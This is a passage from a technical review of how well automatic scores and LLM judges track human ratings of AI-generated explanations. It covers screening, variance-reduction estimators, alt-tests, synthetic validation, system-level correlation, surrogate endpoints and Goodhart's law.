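If the developer sends the 200 lowest-scoring of 1,000 explanations to human reviewers, then under the normal model with ρ = 0.67, those 200 include about 68 of the 100 that people would rate lowest. The number is 61 with ρ = 0.60 and 72 with ρ = 0.71. Choosing 200 at random would include about 20.

The screen saves four-fifths of the reviewing but misses about a third of the 100 worst explanations. Two-thirds of the flagged explanations are not among the worst 100, and people rate about 22 of the 200 above the median. To catch 90 of the worst 100, the developer would have to flag about 420. The score is therefore useful for deciding what to review first, but automatically rejecting the flagged explanations would discard some good ones, and automatically approving the rest would let through many bad ones.

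Screening out the lowest-scoring explanations lowers the correlation among the rest because their scores vary less. Under the same model, the Pearson correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.59 among the top four-fifths by score, and to 0.50 among the top half. A developer who has already removed the weak explanations shouldn't rely on the original 0.67 to rank the rest.

Real errors are often lopsided in a way that the normal model leaves out. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had crowdworkers judge 1,455 answers from question-answering systems, and compared the verdicts with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference answer:

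| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 285 | 815 |
| Incorrect answers | 19 | 336 |

A screen that flagged every answer below 0.5 would catch 95% of the incorrect ones, but it would also flag 74% of the correct ones. One correct answer defined onomatopoeia as naming something by imitating its sound, and scored only 0.23 because the reference used other words. A high score was more informative, since 94% of the answers above 0.5 were correct, against 76% overall. The exceptions include an answer that matched a wrong reference perfectly. (The question was when a pregnant woman can feel the fetus move, and both gave 37 to 41 weeks.)

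Oliva and colleagues cite similar evidence for whole systems, where word-overlap metrics were better at identifying poor systems than at separating medium from good output. Span agreement may well have the same weakness. Researchers can check for it in a validation study by publishing the scatterplot, or a table like the one above, alongside ρ.

### Adding scores to a small set of ratings

A developer often needs only the average rating for a set of explanations. Suppose they want to estimate the mean rating that people would give to 10,000 explanations, but can get only 100 of them rated. If those 100 are chosen at random, their mean rating is an unbiased but noisy estimate. The mean span agreement of all 10,000 is precise, but it doesn't directly measure how people would rate the explanations.

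Chaganty and colleagues combine the two with a control variate, a standard device in simulation for removing noise with the help of a related quantity whose average is already known. Let yᵢ be the human rating of explanation i and gᵢ its automatic score, rescaled over the whole collection to have mean 0 and variance 1. With α for the covariance between ratings and rescaled scores,

estimate = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − α gᵢ).

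If the n rated explanations happen to score higher than the collection as a whole, their ratings are probably too high as well, and the second term corrects for this. The eight-item example shows the arithmetic. The mean rating is 3.13 and the mean span agreement is 0.439. Suppose the whole collection averages 0.500. The regression line through the eight points rises by 2.58 rating points per unit of span agreement, so the estimate goes up by 2.58 × 0.061, or 0.16, to 3.28. (A real study would need far more than eight ratings to estimate that slope.)

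The score can be biased without biasing the estimate, because only its *differences* from its own average enter the formula. When the unrated explanations greatly outnumber the rated ones, the variance of the estimate falls by the factor

1 − r²,

where r is the Pearson correlation between the score and the ratings. With r = 0.67 the factor is 0.55, so 100 ratings do the work of about 180. With 0.60 they do the work of 156, and with 0.71 of 202.

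Banerjee and colleagues report Spearman correlations, but the gain depends on the Pearson correlation, which could be higher or lower. Under the normal model it is slightly higher, at 0.69. In the eight-item example it is only 0.56, although ρ is 0.67, and 100 ratings combined with the metric would give the same precision as 145 ratings alone. The gain also depends on the correlation within the collection whose mean the developer wants to estimate. If that collection comes from a single model, a correlation pooled over two models may overstate the gain.

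Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to machine-learning predictions. In the form given by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*,

estimate = mean score of the unrated items + mean of (rating − score) over the rated items.

This plain version suits an LLM judge that already answers on the raters' scale. If the judge is one point too generous throughout, the first term is one point too high and the second is one point too low, so the errors cancel. When scores and ratings have equal variance and there are many unrated items, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − r) times what the ratings alone would give. That factor is 0.66 for r = 0.67, but for any r below 0.5 it exceeds 1, and the plain version adds noise.

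According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a later version called PPI++ tunes how much the predictions contribute. With the best weight, the estimator can't have a higher variance than the ratings alone, and for n rated and N unrated items the factor becomes

1 − r² × N / (N + n).

The benefit grows with the number of unrated explanations. With r = 0.67, 100 ratings give an estimate as precise as 129 ratings alone would if there are 100 unrated explanations, 168 if there are 900, and 180 if there are 10,000. Span agreement still requires a human rationale for each unrated explanation.

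### One rating each or three

Noise in the ratings limits the gain, because the score can't predict it. With V for the variance of the true scores and E for that of one rater's errors, as before, and ρ_t for the correlation between the automatic score and the true scores, Chaganty and colleagues show that the variance of their estimate from n single ratings is

(V (1 − ρ_t²) + E) / n.

Even a perfect score removes only the first part. This has a consequence for how to spend a fixed number of ratings. Take 300 ratings, the single-rater reliability of 0.4 assumed earlier, and a correlation of 0.67 with three-person averages. The table gives the variance of the estimated mean, in units of the variance of one rating, when there are many unrated explanations:

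| Use of 300 ratings | Ratings alone | With span agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three ratings for each of 100 explanations | 0.0060 | 0.0033 |
| One rating for each of 300 explanations | 0.0033 | 0.0024 |

Spreading the ratings over 300 explanations, with no automatic score at all, is about as precise as keeping three ratings each and adding span agreement. A developer who wants only the mean should therefore spread the ratings out first. The score then reduces the variance by a further 27%. (Three ratings per explanation are still useful for measuring reliability, which single ratings can't reveal.)

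The developer can also use the score before collecting ratings instead of afterwards. They sort the explanations by score, divide them into five groups of equal size, and have people rate 20 random explanations from each. The plain mean of those 100 ratings is unbiased. Because every part of the score range is equally represented, it is as precise as the mean of about 167 randomly sampled ratings when r is 0.67 and the data are roughly normal. The control variate would match 181 ratings, so this simpler method provides most of the gain.

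*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends, based on experiments with fixed collections of outputs, using scores to organize a simple sample for human rating first and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also allocates more human ratings to the kinds of items on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Its estimator weights each rating by the item's known probability of selection, so the estimate stays sound even if the judge's predictions are bad. The paper also derives how many human ratings a study needs for a chosen statistical power. These methods don't work if people rate only the explanations with low scores, because the ratings then contain no information about the rest.

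### Savings in practice

Measured savings have been smaller than 45%. Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers, and found that automatic metrics reduced the number needed by 7 to 13%. The metrics correlated only weakly with judgements of single outputs (0.31 for one question-answering system). The judgements were also noisy, since for most of the rating questions, different raters' scores for the same item varied about as much as true scores varied between items.

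When crowdworkers edited a summary to improve it, instead of rating its overall quality from 1 to 3, the noise relative to the real differences fell to about a third. For one summarization system, the gain from adding an automatic metric rose from 6 to 15%. But editing cost $0.40 per summary against $0.15 for rating, and it measures how many edits a text needs, not how good people think it is. A plausibility study could not switch to editing without changing what it measures.

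LLM judges do better than the metrics of 2018, but Dorner and colleagues report that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference to model evaluation rarely increased the effective number of ratings by more than 50%, and never by as much as 100%. They also proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts on a random sample, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can multiply the effective number of ratings by more than 1/(1 − r²). If the judge agrees with the correct verdict no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, r² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most two.

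Consider a model that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge that misjudges 100 of them. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and also rejects 100 right ones, so that half of its rejections are mistaken. Its verdicts then have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, the highest possible with 100 mistakes in this example. Although the judge is right 90% of the time, 100 human checks combined with its verdicts are only as informative as 180 human checks without them.

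Explanations can easily meet the condition for this limit. If people find 90% of a model's explanations convincing, a judge has to agree with them on more than 90% before the multiplier can exceed two. Dorner and colleagues also prove that for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, there are cases in which the judge saves no ratings, so high agreement alone does not guarantee savings. The judges of program-failure explanations discussed earlier, which agreed with people up to 88% of the time with a kappa near zero, come close to such a case.

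The limit of two rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, which may well happen on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The judge of feature descriptions that reached a rank correlation of 0.81 with one researcher could multiply the value of ratings by 2.9 if its Pearson correlation was similar. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, multipliers above two appeared only when strong models judged weaker ones. For span agreement, the correlation is the tighter constraint, because a multiplier of two requires an r of 0.71.

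### The case for replacing raters

The best argument for dropping human ratings altogether is that they are imperfect too. A developer has to choose between an automatic score and ratings from a few more fallible people. Span agreement does better than a typical extra rater if two people's ratings correlate at 0.4, the single-rater reliability assumed earlier. This would remain true for any correlation below about 0.56, and the earlier studies of written explanations found agreement of 0.38 or less.

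The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, of Calderon and colleagues turns this comparison into a procedure for LLM judges:

1. Leave out one rater. For each explanation, measure how far the judge's rating and the left-out rater's rating are from those of the remaining raters.
2. Compute the share of explanations on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count toward both.
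3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, ε, which represents the savings from not paying a person.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

In the worked example, people rated explanation E 4, 4 and 5. If a judge gives it a 4 and we leave out the third rater, the judge matches the other two raters and is closer to them than the third rater was with a 5. If we leave out the first rater instead, the judge and that rater tie because both gave a 4.

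The test needs at least three raters and at least 30 explanations, though 50 to 100 are usually enough. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompting. For scores on a different scale, such as span agreement, they suggest comparing ranks instead of ratings. They also recommend a separate test for each domain. Replacing human raters on three tasks in five languages would therefore first require 15 tests and, with three ratings for each of 50 to 100 explanations, between 2,250 and 4,500 human ratings.

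The verdict also depends heavily on the margin ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With ε at 0.1, if a crowdworker is at least as close as the judge on 80% of explanations, the judge can pass by being at least as close as the crowdworker on just over 70%, given enough data. In their experiments, with ε below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset, and with ε above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given a particular view of what human ratings cost, and other researchers can reasonably disagree with that view.

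A judge can pass the alt-test without distinguishing good items from bad. The small model Mistral-v3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the expert ratings of summaries in SummEval, but it scored highest of the six judges on the alt-test's measure for comparing them. It passed the test on one quality, consistency, where 89% of the human ratings were 5 and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues regard this as a real form of alignment that correlation misses, and offer a version of the test that gives rare ratings more weight. A developer who wants to find the few unconvincing explanations needs both the weighted test and the correlation.

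*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people rate every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. The model passes if the replacement does not lower alpha by more than a set margin. The default margin is a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, 35% passed with a standard prompt. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, 47% passed, but trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

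That margin is lenient when people disagree. If the human alpha is 0.38, as for the diagram descriptions, the model can pass even if the mixed panel's alpha drops to about 0.32. The model is in two of that panel's three pairs of raters, so it needs an agreement of only about 0.29 with individual people. By the attenuation formula, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.47 with the raters' shared opinion, compared with 0.62 for a typical person. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out the ratings of legal analyses (0.09) and the crowdworkers' ratings of explanations of hateful tweets (0.14).

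Both tests compare the machine with one rater, so passing them doesn't justify replacing a whole panel. They also take the raters' common opinion as the standard. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could help a machine pass by recruiting weak raters, and ask researchers to publish the raters' agreement and qualifications.

### Synthetic validation data

Another approach replaces human ratings with known levels of damage to a text. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) ask a language model to damage reference texts to a specified degree, from level 0 (a harmless paraphrase) to level 5 (severe fabrication). They then compute the Spearman correlation between a metric's scores and these levels, with the sign reversed so that less damage counts as better.

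To see whether this works, Eigler and colleagues took datasets with human judgements. They correlated each of many versions of seven metrics with the human judgements and with the damage levels, then correlated the two lists of results. A high value of this "meta-correlation" means that choosing metrics with synthetic data would lead to the same choices as using human judgements.

| Task | Meta-correlation, across models and prompts |
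|---|---|
| Questions in Czech and Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Summarization | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| Translation | 0.27 to 0.95 |

The highest translation values are partly an artefact. They come from Czech to Ukrainian, where the standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters and fails so badly that any method would rank it low. On summaries, the result depends so much on which model is used to damage the text that a researcher without human data could not know whether to trust it.

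Even a meta-correlation of 0.96 measures only agreement on the order of the metrics. If three metrics correlated at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with people's ratings and at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with damage levels, the meta-correlation would be 1. Synthetic correlations are likely to be too high because the damaged texts range from harmless paraphrases to severe fabrications, and they are easier to order than most real output, which varies less. A synthetic correlation of 0.67 would therefore not support the calculations above.

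None of the tasks in the study involved explanations, which raise a further difficulty. The damage levels measure only how far a text departs from the meaning of a reference, so a fluent explanation with an invented reason may be badly damaged and still persuade most readers. Eigler and colleagues say that new tasks may still need a small set of human judgements to check the method. For plausibility, those judgements would have to come from people rating real explanations.

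## Comparing systems and conditions with a correlated score

Researchers mostly use automatic scores to find out which of two models, prompts or languages produces explanations that people find more convincing, so they compare the average score for each. The correlation of 0.67 does not validate this use, because it is an item-level correlation, computed across individual explanations, and can be high even when the score puts two averages in the wrong order.

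### A reversal

Suppose a researcher has four explanations from each of two conditions, such as two prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Scores | Mean score | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.0 |

Within each condition, the score ranks the explanations in the same order as the human ratings, so ρ is 1. Across all eight explanations, ρ is 0.81, well above the 0.67 in the 2026 study. But B has the higher mean score even though people rated A higher on average, so a researcher who relied on the score would choose the wrong condition.

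In condition A, the rating equals 1 + 10 × score. In condition B, it equals −0.5 + 10 × score. People therefore give an explanation from B 1.5 points less than an explanation from A with the same score. The difference between the mean ratings combines the slope with this offset:

10 × (0.35 − 0.25) − 1.5 = −0.5.

An item-level correlation depends mainly on the slope and on how far the ratings scatter around the line. It contains very little information about the offset, which decides the comparison here.

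Realistic offsets are even harder to see in a pooled correlation. Take two conditions with equal numbers of explanations and a Pearson correlation of w within each. Let s be the amount by which B exceeds A in mean score, and t the amount by which it exceeds A in mean rating, both in within-condition standard deviations. The pooled correlation is

(w + st/4) / √((1 + s²/4)(1 + t²/4)).

With w = 0.70 and s = 0.3, the pooled correlation is 0.71 if people also prefer B by 0.3 standard deviations, and 0.66 if they prefer A by the same amount. A study with 300 explanations could not reliably distinguish these two values, even though the score ranks A and B correctly only in the first case.

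### Explanations in English and in the input's language

Banerjee and colleagues' main claims are comparisons of this kind. They concluded that explaining a non-English input in English, rather than in its own language, often increases agreement with human rationales but makes explanations less faithful. They call this a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. The plausibility part of this claim holds only if people find the explanations more convincing on average when switching to English raises span agreement.

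| Task | Comparisons in which span agreement rose with English | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 6 of 8 | +0.085 |
| FEVER | 6 of 8 | +0.011 |
| HateXplain | 4 of 8 | −0.022 |

Each comparison covers one model and one input language. The changes range from a fall of 0.081 to a rise of 0.250, both on Chinese inference problems but with different models.

A change of language could easily produce an offset. Raters read the written explanation, which switches to English, while the cited words always stay in the input's language. A bilingual Bengali speaker might find the English text more polished, or might find it odd to read English reasons for a judgement about Bengali text. Either reaction would change the ratings without changing span agreement. This also affects the paper's conclusion that English explanations of hate speech are worse on both counts. Span agreement fell slightly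 on that task, but a more fluent explanation could still have convinced more people.

The faithfulness half of the claim does not depend on the correlation with ratings, because the faithfulness test does not use plausibility judgments. Banerjee and colleagues masked the cited words and checked how often the model's label changed. It changed less often with English explanations in all 24 comparisons.

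They also checked whether changes in span agreement go along with changes in BERTScore. This is the right kind of test for a comparison, but it used BERTScore instead of the human ratings. In the published figures, the two scores move in the same direction in all 24 comparisons (the paper's own count is 42 of 48). Both scores compare the cited words with the same human references, so their agreement is no evidence that people's opinions moved too.

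### The transitivity bound

Even if English raises span agreement, and span agreement goes with higher ratings, English may not raise ratings, because two variables that each correlate positively with a third do not always correlate positively with each other. *Paradoxes in Film Ratings* describes a set of films in which newer films tended to be longer (correlation 0.51) and longer films tended to have higher ratings (0.32), but newer films did not have higher ratings (−0.15, not clearly different from zero).

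Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations have to be to guarantee a given third one. Let a be the correlation between a change and the score, where the change is coded 0 for the old condition and 1 for the new one. Let b be the correlation between the score and the ratings. The correlation c between the change and the ratings must then satisfy

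ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The lower limit is above zero when a²b² is greater than (1 − a²)(1 − b²). Multiplying out and cancelling a²b² leaves

a² + b² > 1.

Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables, treated as directions in space. If the angle between the change and the score and the angle between the score and the ratings add up to less than 90 degrees, the change and the ratings must be positively correlated. A correlation of 0.67 is an angle of about 48 degrees, so the other angle must be less than about 42 degrees to guarantee this. The bound also holds for Spearman correlations, because they are Pearson correlations of ranks.

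With b = 0.67, a must exceed 0.74. For two conditions of equal size, the mean scores must then differ by about 2.2 within-condition standard deviations. If span agreement has a standard deviation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, the required difference is 0.44. The largest rise in the language comparisons was 0.25, and the average rise on e-SNLI was 0.085.

Part of this gap comes from noise in the ratings, which lowers b but averages out when a researcher compares means. If single-rater reliability is 0.4, the corrected correlation with noise-free ratings is 0.82, and a only has to exceed 0.57. The required difference then falls to about 0.28, which is still larger than any rise in the study.

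A score can be useful evidence even without a guarantee. According to the post *When is correlation transitive?*, when two correlations are positive, the third tends to be positive as well. The possible values of c are centred on ab, which is positive when a and b are. For the average rise on e-SNLI, a is about 0.21 and c can lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.87. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance of a positive link would be 60%, compared with 78% for the largest rise. Most real changes probably have offsets well short of these extremes, so the true odds are likely to be better. Still, a small rise in span agreement is weak evidence that people would prefer the new explanations.

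### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often want to replace a slow outcome such as survival with a faster one, called a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, Prentice's 1989 definition requires a surrogate to be associated with the true outcome and to capture differences between treatments. In Prentice's test, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes it, a researcher predicts the true outcome from both the treatment and the surrogate, and checks whether the treatment still makes a difference. In the reversal example, the treatment would still make a difference of 1.5 points.

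Fleming and DeMets (1996) summed up the problem as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) showed that even a perfect correlation within each treatment group does not guarantee a correct comparison between the groups. The reversal example has the same structure.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe a breast cancer case in which tumour disappearance predicted individual patients' outcomes much better than it predicted treatment effects. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours disappeared after drug treatment before surgery relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on how many tumours disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death, with a 95% interval of 0 to 25%. One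 reason is confounding, since patients with milder disease do better on both outcomes whichever drug they get. Easy inputs could similarly confound the link between explanation scores and human ratings, by making it easier for a model both to cite the expected words and to write something convincing.

Other surrogates have passed the stricter test. For one group of drugs against early breast cancer, survival without a relapse had a correlation of 0.90 with overall survival in individual patients, and treatment effects on relapse-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Buyse and colleagues could establish this only because they had several trials that measured both outcomes. The same test for an explanation metric would need several comparisons between models, prompts or languages, each with average metric scores and average human ratings.

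### Correlation across systems

Researchers on summarization and translation have long used such sets. A system-level correlation pairs each system's average score with its average human rating. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, write it for N systems and M judged inputs as

r_SYS = corr of the N pairs ((1/M) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ, (1/M) Σⱼ zᵢⱼ),

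where xᵢⱼ is the score and zᵢⱼ the human rating of system i's output for input j.

The system-level correlation can be far higher than the item-level one. Suppose that the choice of system accounts for 10% of the variance in both scores and ratings, that the score captures these system effects exactly, and that the remaining variation in scores is unrelated to the remaining variation in ratings. The item-level correlation is then only 0.10. Averaging 100 outputs per system removes most of the unrelated variation and raises the correlation to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or 0.92. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a case among conversational systems in which metrics with a perfect system-level correlation had item-level agreement between 0.12 and 0.61. The correlation can also be lower at the aggregate level, as in the reversal example, where it is 0.81 across items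 and −1 across the two conditions.

A good item-level correlation does not guarantee a good system-level correlation, or vice versa. The item-level correlation matters for screening single explanations, and the system-level correlation for choosing between systems. Oliva and colleagues found that metrics for generated text generally do better at the system level.

The main weakness of system-level correlation is that a study with thousands of ratings may have only a dozen systems. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), all the correlations between metrics and human ratings were statistically significant across sentences, but only one was significant across systems. Deutsch and colleagues evaluated ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric, on 16 summarization systems with 100 judged summaries each. The 95% interval for its system-level τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be useless or excellent.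 Scoring every system on all 11,490 available articles, instead of only the 100 that people had judged, narrowed such intervals by 51% on average in that dataset. In a second dataset they narrowed by only 16%, because the human averages remained noisy.

With few systems, a large difference between correlations can reflect only a few pairs. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Two judges reached a τ of 0.889 and two reached 0.667, which means the second two disagreed with the human ranking on four more pairs. For every judge, including one with a τ of 0.167, the result was within the range expected if the judge's disagreements with people were random. With nine systems, τ alone could not distinguish a judge with a systematic bias from a noisy one.

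The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined YiSi-2, a translation metric that had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems. Without two outlying systems, the correlation was −0.01. The metric's scores separated a very bad system from the rest, but were unrelated to how people rated the rest. Spearman correlation is less sensitive to such outliers, but they can still affect it.

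Researchers usually need to compare systems with similar scores. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers on summarization and found that the average reported improvement was 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, a metric that counts shared words. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgement was close to zero. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same concern about LLMs that judge search results. Adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

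### A correlation across about 15 configurations

Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022), in *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*, show how easily the level of analysis can become unclear. They studied models that answer questions about film scenes and explain their answers. To score an answer automatically, they found which of four candidate answers shared the most words with it and counted the answer as right if that candidate was the correct one. Five crowdworkers judged how likely each of 600 answers was, given the image and the question. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.56 between the automatic score and these judgements, with p < 0.028.

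That p-value is far too large for a correlation across 600 answers. It fits a correlation across about 15 points, which suggests that each point was the average for one model configuration. Palaskar and colleagues don't give the number of points with the result, so this is an inference from the p-value. If it is right, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.02 to 0.85. The correlation also concerns the plausibility of *answers*, so it can't support a score for explanations.

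For explanations, they give average BERTScores and average human ratings side by side. The figures below are for one model with different ways of representing the image, on simple questions about pictures:

| Image input | BERTScore | Human plausibility (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 70.8 |
| Automatic captions | 91.2 | 75.5 |
| Detected objects | 91.1 | 76.4 |
| CLIP image features | 90.9 | 75.8 |

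BERTScore and the human ratings both put the model without an image last, so the metric detected the large difference. Among the other three versions, the one with captions has the highest BERTScore and the lowest human rating. With 300 rated explanations per version, these small differences in ratings may be due to chance, so they can't show whether BERTScore orders the three versions correctly.

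### The HotpotQA study

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed system-level study of explanations. It covers an older kind of system, but few other studies have collected human ratings for a whole group of competing systems. The systems answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each system receives a question and passages from ten articles, then returns an answer and the sentences that support it, which serve as the explanation. A public leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which combines overlap with the correct answer and overlap with the sentences that human annotators marked.

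Schuff and colleagues took ten real systems from the leaderboard and built five artificial ones from the human annotations. Three of the artificial systems gave correct answers, with the correct facts, random facts, or every sentence of the ten passages as the explanation. The other two gave random answers, with either correct or random facts. They recruited 75 crowdworkers, five for each system, and showed each person 25 questions answered by a single system. For every question, people rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct (utility) and whether it helped them understand how the model reached the answer (consistency). They also judged the answer's correctness, and at the end rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. Participants did not directly rate how convincing an explanation was, though utility and consistency come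 close.

Most values of Kendall's τ between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5, and Schuff and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect human ratings poorly. For example, one system cited everything, about 924 words per question. Its joint-F1 was 0.12, against 1.00 for the human-annotated facts, yet people rated its usability at 85.8 out of 100, against 83.3. With five raters each, that difference means little, but the joint-F1 scores would predict a large difference in the other direction. The human-annotated version ranked behind eight other systems on usability.

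The low correlations partly reflect the level of analysis. A label in the appendix suggests that Schuff and colleagues correlated scores with the ratings of individual participants, not with system averages. Averaging over five people removes some noise, and τ (in the τ-b version) calculated from the published averages is higher:

| Human rating | τ with joint-F1, all 15 systems | τ with joint-F1, 10 real systems |
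|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Usability | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Utility | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Joint-F1 therefore orders systems by consistency and usability better than the original figures suggest. For utility, it separates the real systems from most of the artificial ones but hardly orders the real systems. The correlations are also fragile. Leaving out DecompRC, a real system that entered the leaderboard with answers only, lowers τ among the real systems from 0.41 to 0.26 for consistency and from 0.08 to −0.20 for utility. Different people rated each system, so a strict group of five could lower a system's average even if its explanations were no worse than another system's.

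Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could account for the correlations among many variables. They settled on four:

- The scores for answers grouped with people's ratings of correctness.
- The scores for supporting facts grouped with joint-F1, without any human rating.
- Consistency, usability and utility grouped with three other automatic scores, among them joint-recall and joint-precision.
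- The two measures of explanation length formed a group of their own.

They infer that automatic scores can measure whether people think an answer is correct, but that no score matches one particular human judgement of an explanation. They add that joint-recall and joint-precision may suit perceived quality better than joint-F1, which decides the ranking.

The first inference is reasonable, since the scores and the human ratings both measured whether the answer was right. The separation of joint-F1 from the ratings is less certain. The analysis fitted 20 variables with data from only 15 systems, so the result that puts joint-F1 in one group and its two components in another may not hold for other systems. Some of the artificial systems also combine good answers with bad facts or the reverse, which real systems rarely do. These combinations help to separate the answer scores from the fact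 scores and may have produced part of the pattern.

### Goodhart's law

For the study's best-known result, Schuff and colleagues calculated τ between joint-F1 and the human ratings for the systems submitted within a 12-month window, then moved the window forward. The correlations fell from moderately positive values to lower and even negative ones. The researchers interpret this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. On this reading, early systems earned high scores by explaining well, while later developers found ways to raise joint-F1 that didn't help users.

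That could have happened, but the evidence for it is weak. With ten real systems over about three years, an average window contains three or four. If four systems are ranked at random, τ will be at least 0.67 or at most −0.67 a third of the time. Neighbouring windows also share most of their systems, so one unusual system entering or leaving can look like a trend.

Translation researchers had already seen a similar pattern in 2019, when the organisers of a yearly competition found that, for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metric scores and human ratings fell towards zero or below as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems. Mathur and colleagues repeated the analysis with fixed-size windows of consecutively ranked systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 across the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 across the top four. Larger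 windows gave steadier correlations, with no consistent link to system quality. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the low values may simply come from comparing systems too close in quality to separate.

The same could be true of HotpotQA, where five of the ten real systems had a joint-F1 between 0.71 and 0.77. If most of the later systems were among these five, the correlation would fall even if nobody had exploited the score. The real system with the highest joint-F1, FE2H on ALBERT, published in 2022, also had the highest usability rating and shared the highest consistency rating, whereas Goodhart's law predicts that the systems with the highest scores should disappoint people.

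A score can also lose validity for reasons unrelated to optimization. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival in an earlier analysis, but 46% in a later, larger one. One likely reason is that patients by then had more effective treatments available after their disease worsened. Similarly, a score validated on one generation of language models may fail on the next because the new models make different mistakes.

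Dietz and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of Goodhart's law, because they changed the optimization and kept everything else the same. They used 60 search systems from a 2024 competition and an LLM judge called Umbrela, which rates how relevant a document is to a query. Umbrela's ranking of the original systems had a τ of 0.84 with the human assessors' ranking. They then reordered each system's results using Umbrela's ratings and scored the systems with Umbrela again. The τ with the human ranking fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 from Umbrela's ratings, but only 0.68 to 0.72 from human ratings.

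Human assessors did find the systems better after their results were reordered, but because the judge had been used to improve the systems, it was less useful for measuring them. This is an extreme case, since the systems had direct access to the ratings that would decide their score. A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest span agreement is also optimizing for the score, though less directly. On FEVER, where quoting more of the evidence can by itself raise the score, the developer may well end up with a prompt that asks for longer quotations.

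Schuff and colleagues recommend periodically retesting a score against human evaluations. This is good advice whether scores lose validity because of optimization, changes in the systems, or both.

### Validating a comparison

Before comparing two conditions, a researcher should calculate the correlation within each. If ρ is 0.7 for Hindi explanations and 0.3 for English explanations of the same inputs, the score measures something different in each language, and the difference between the average scores is hard to interpret. Similar correlations are reassuring but not enough, since both were perfect in the reversal example. Medical statisticians call the within-treatment correlation the adjusted association, and *Evaluation of six months sputum culture conversion as a surrogate endpoint* notes that even a strong one does not validate a surrogate.

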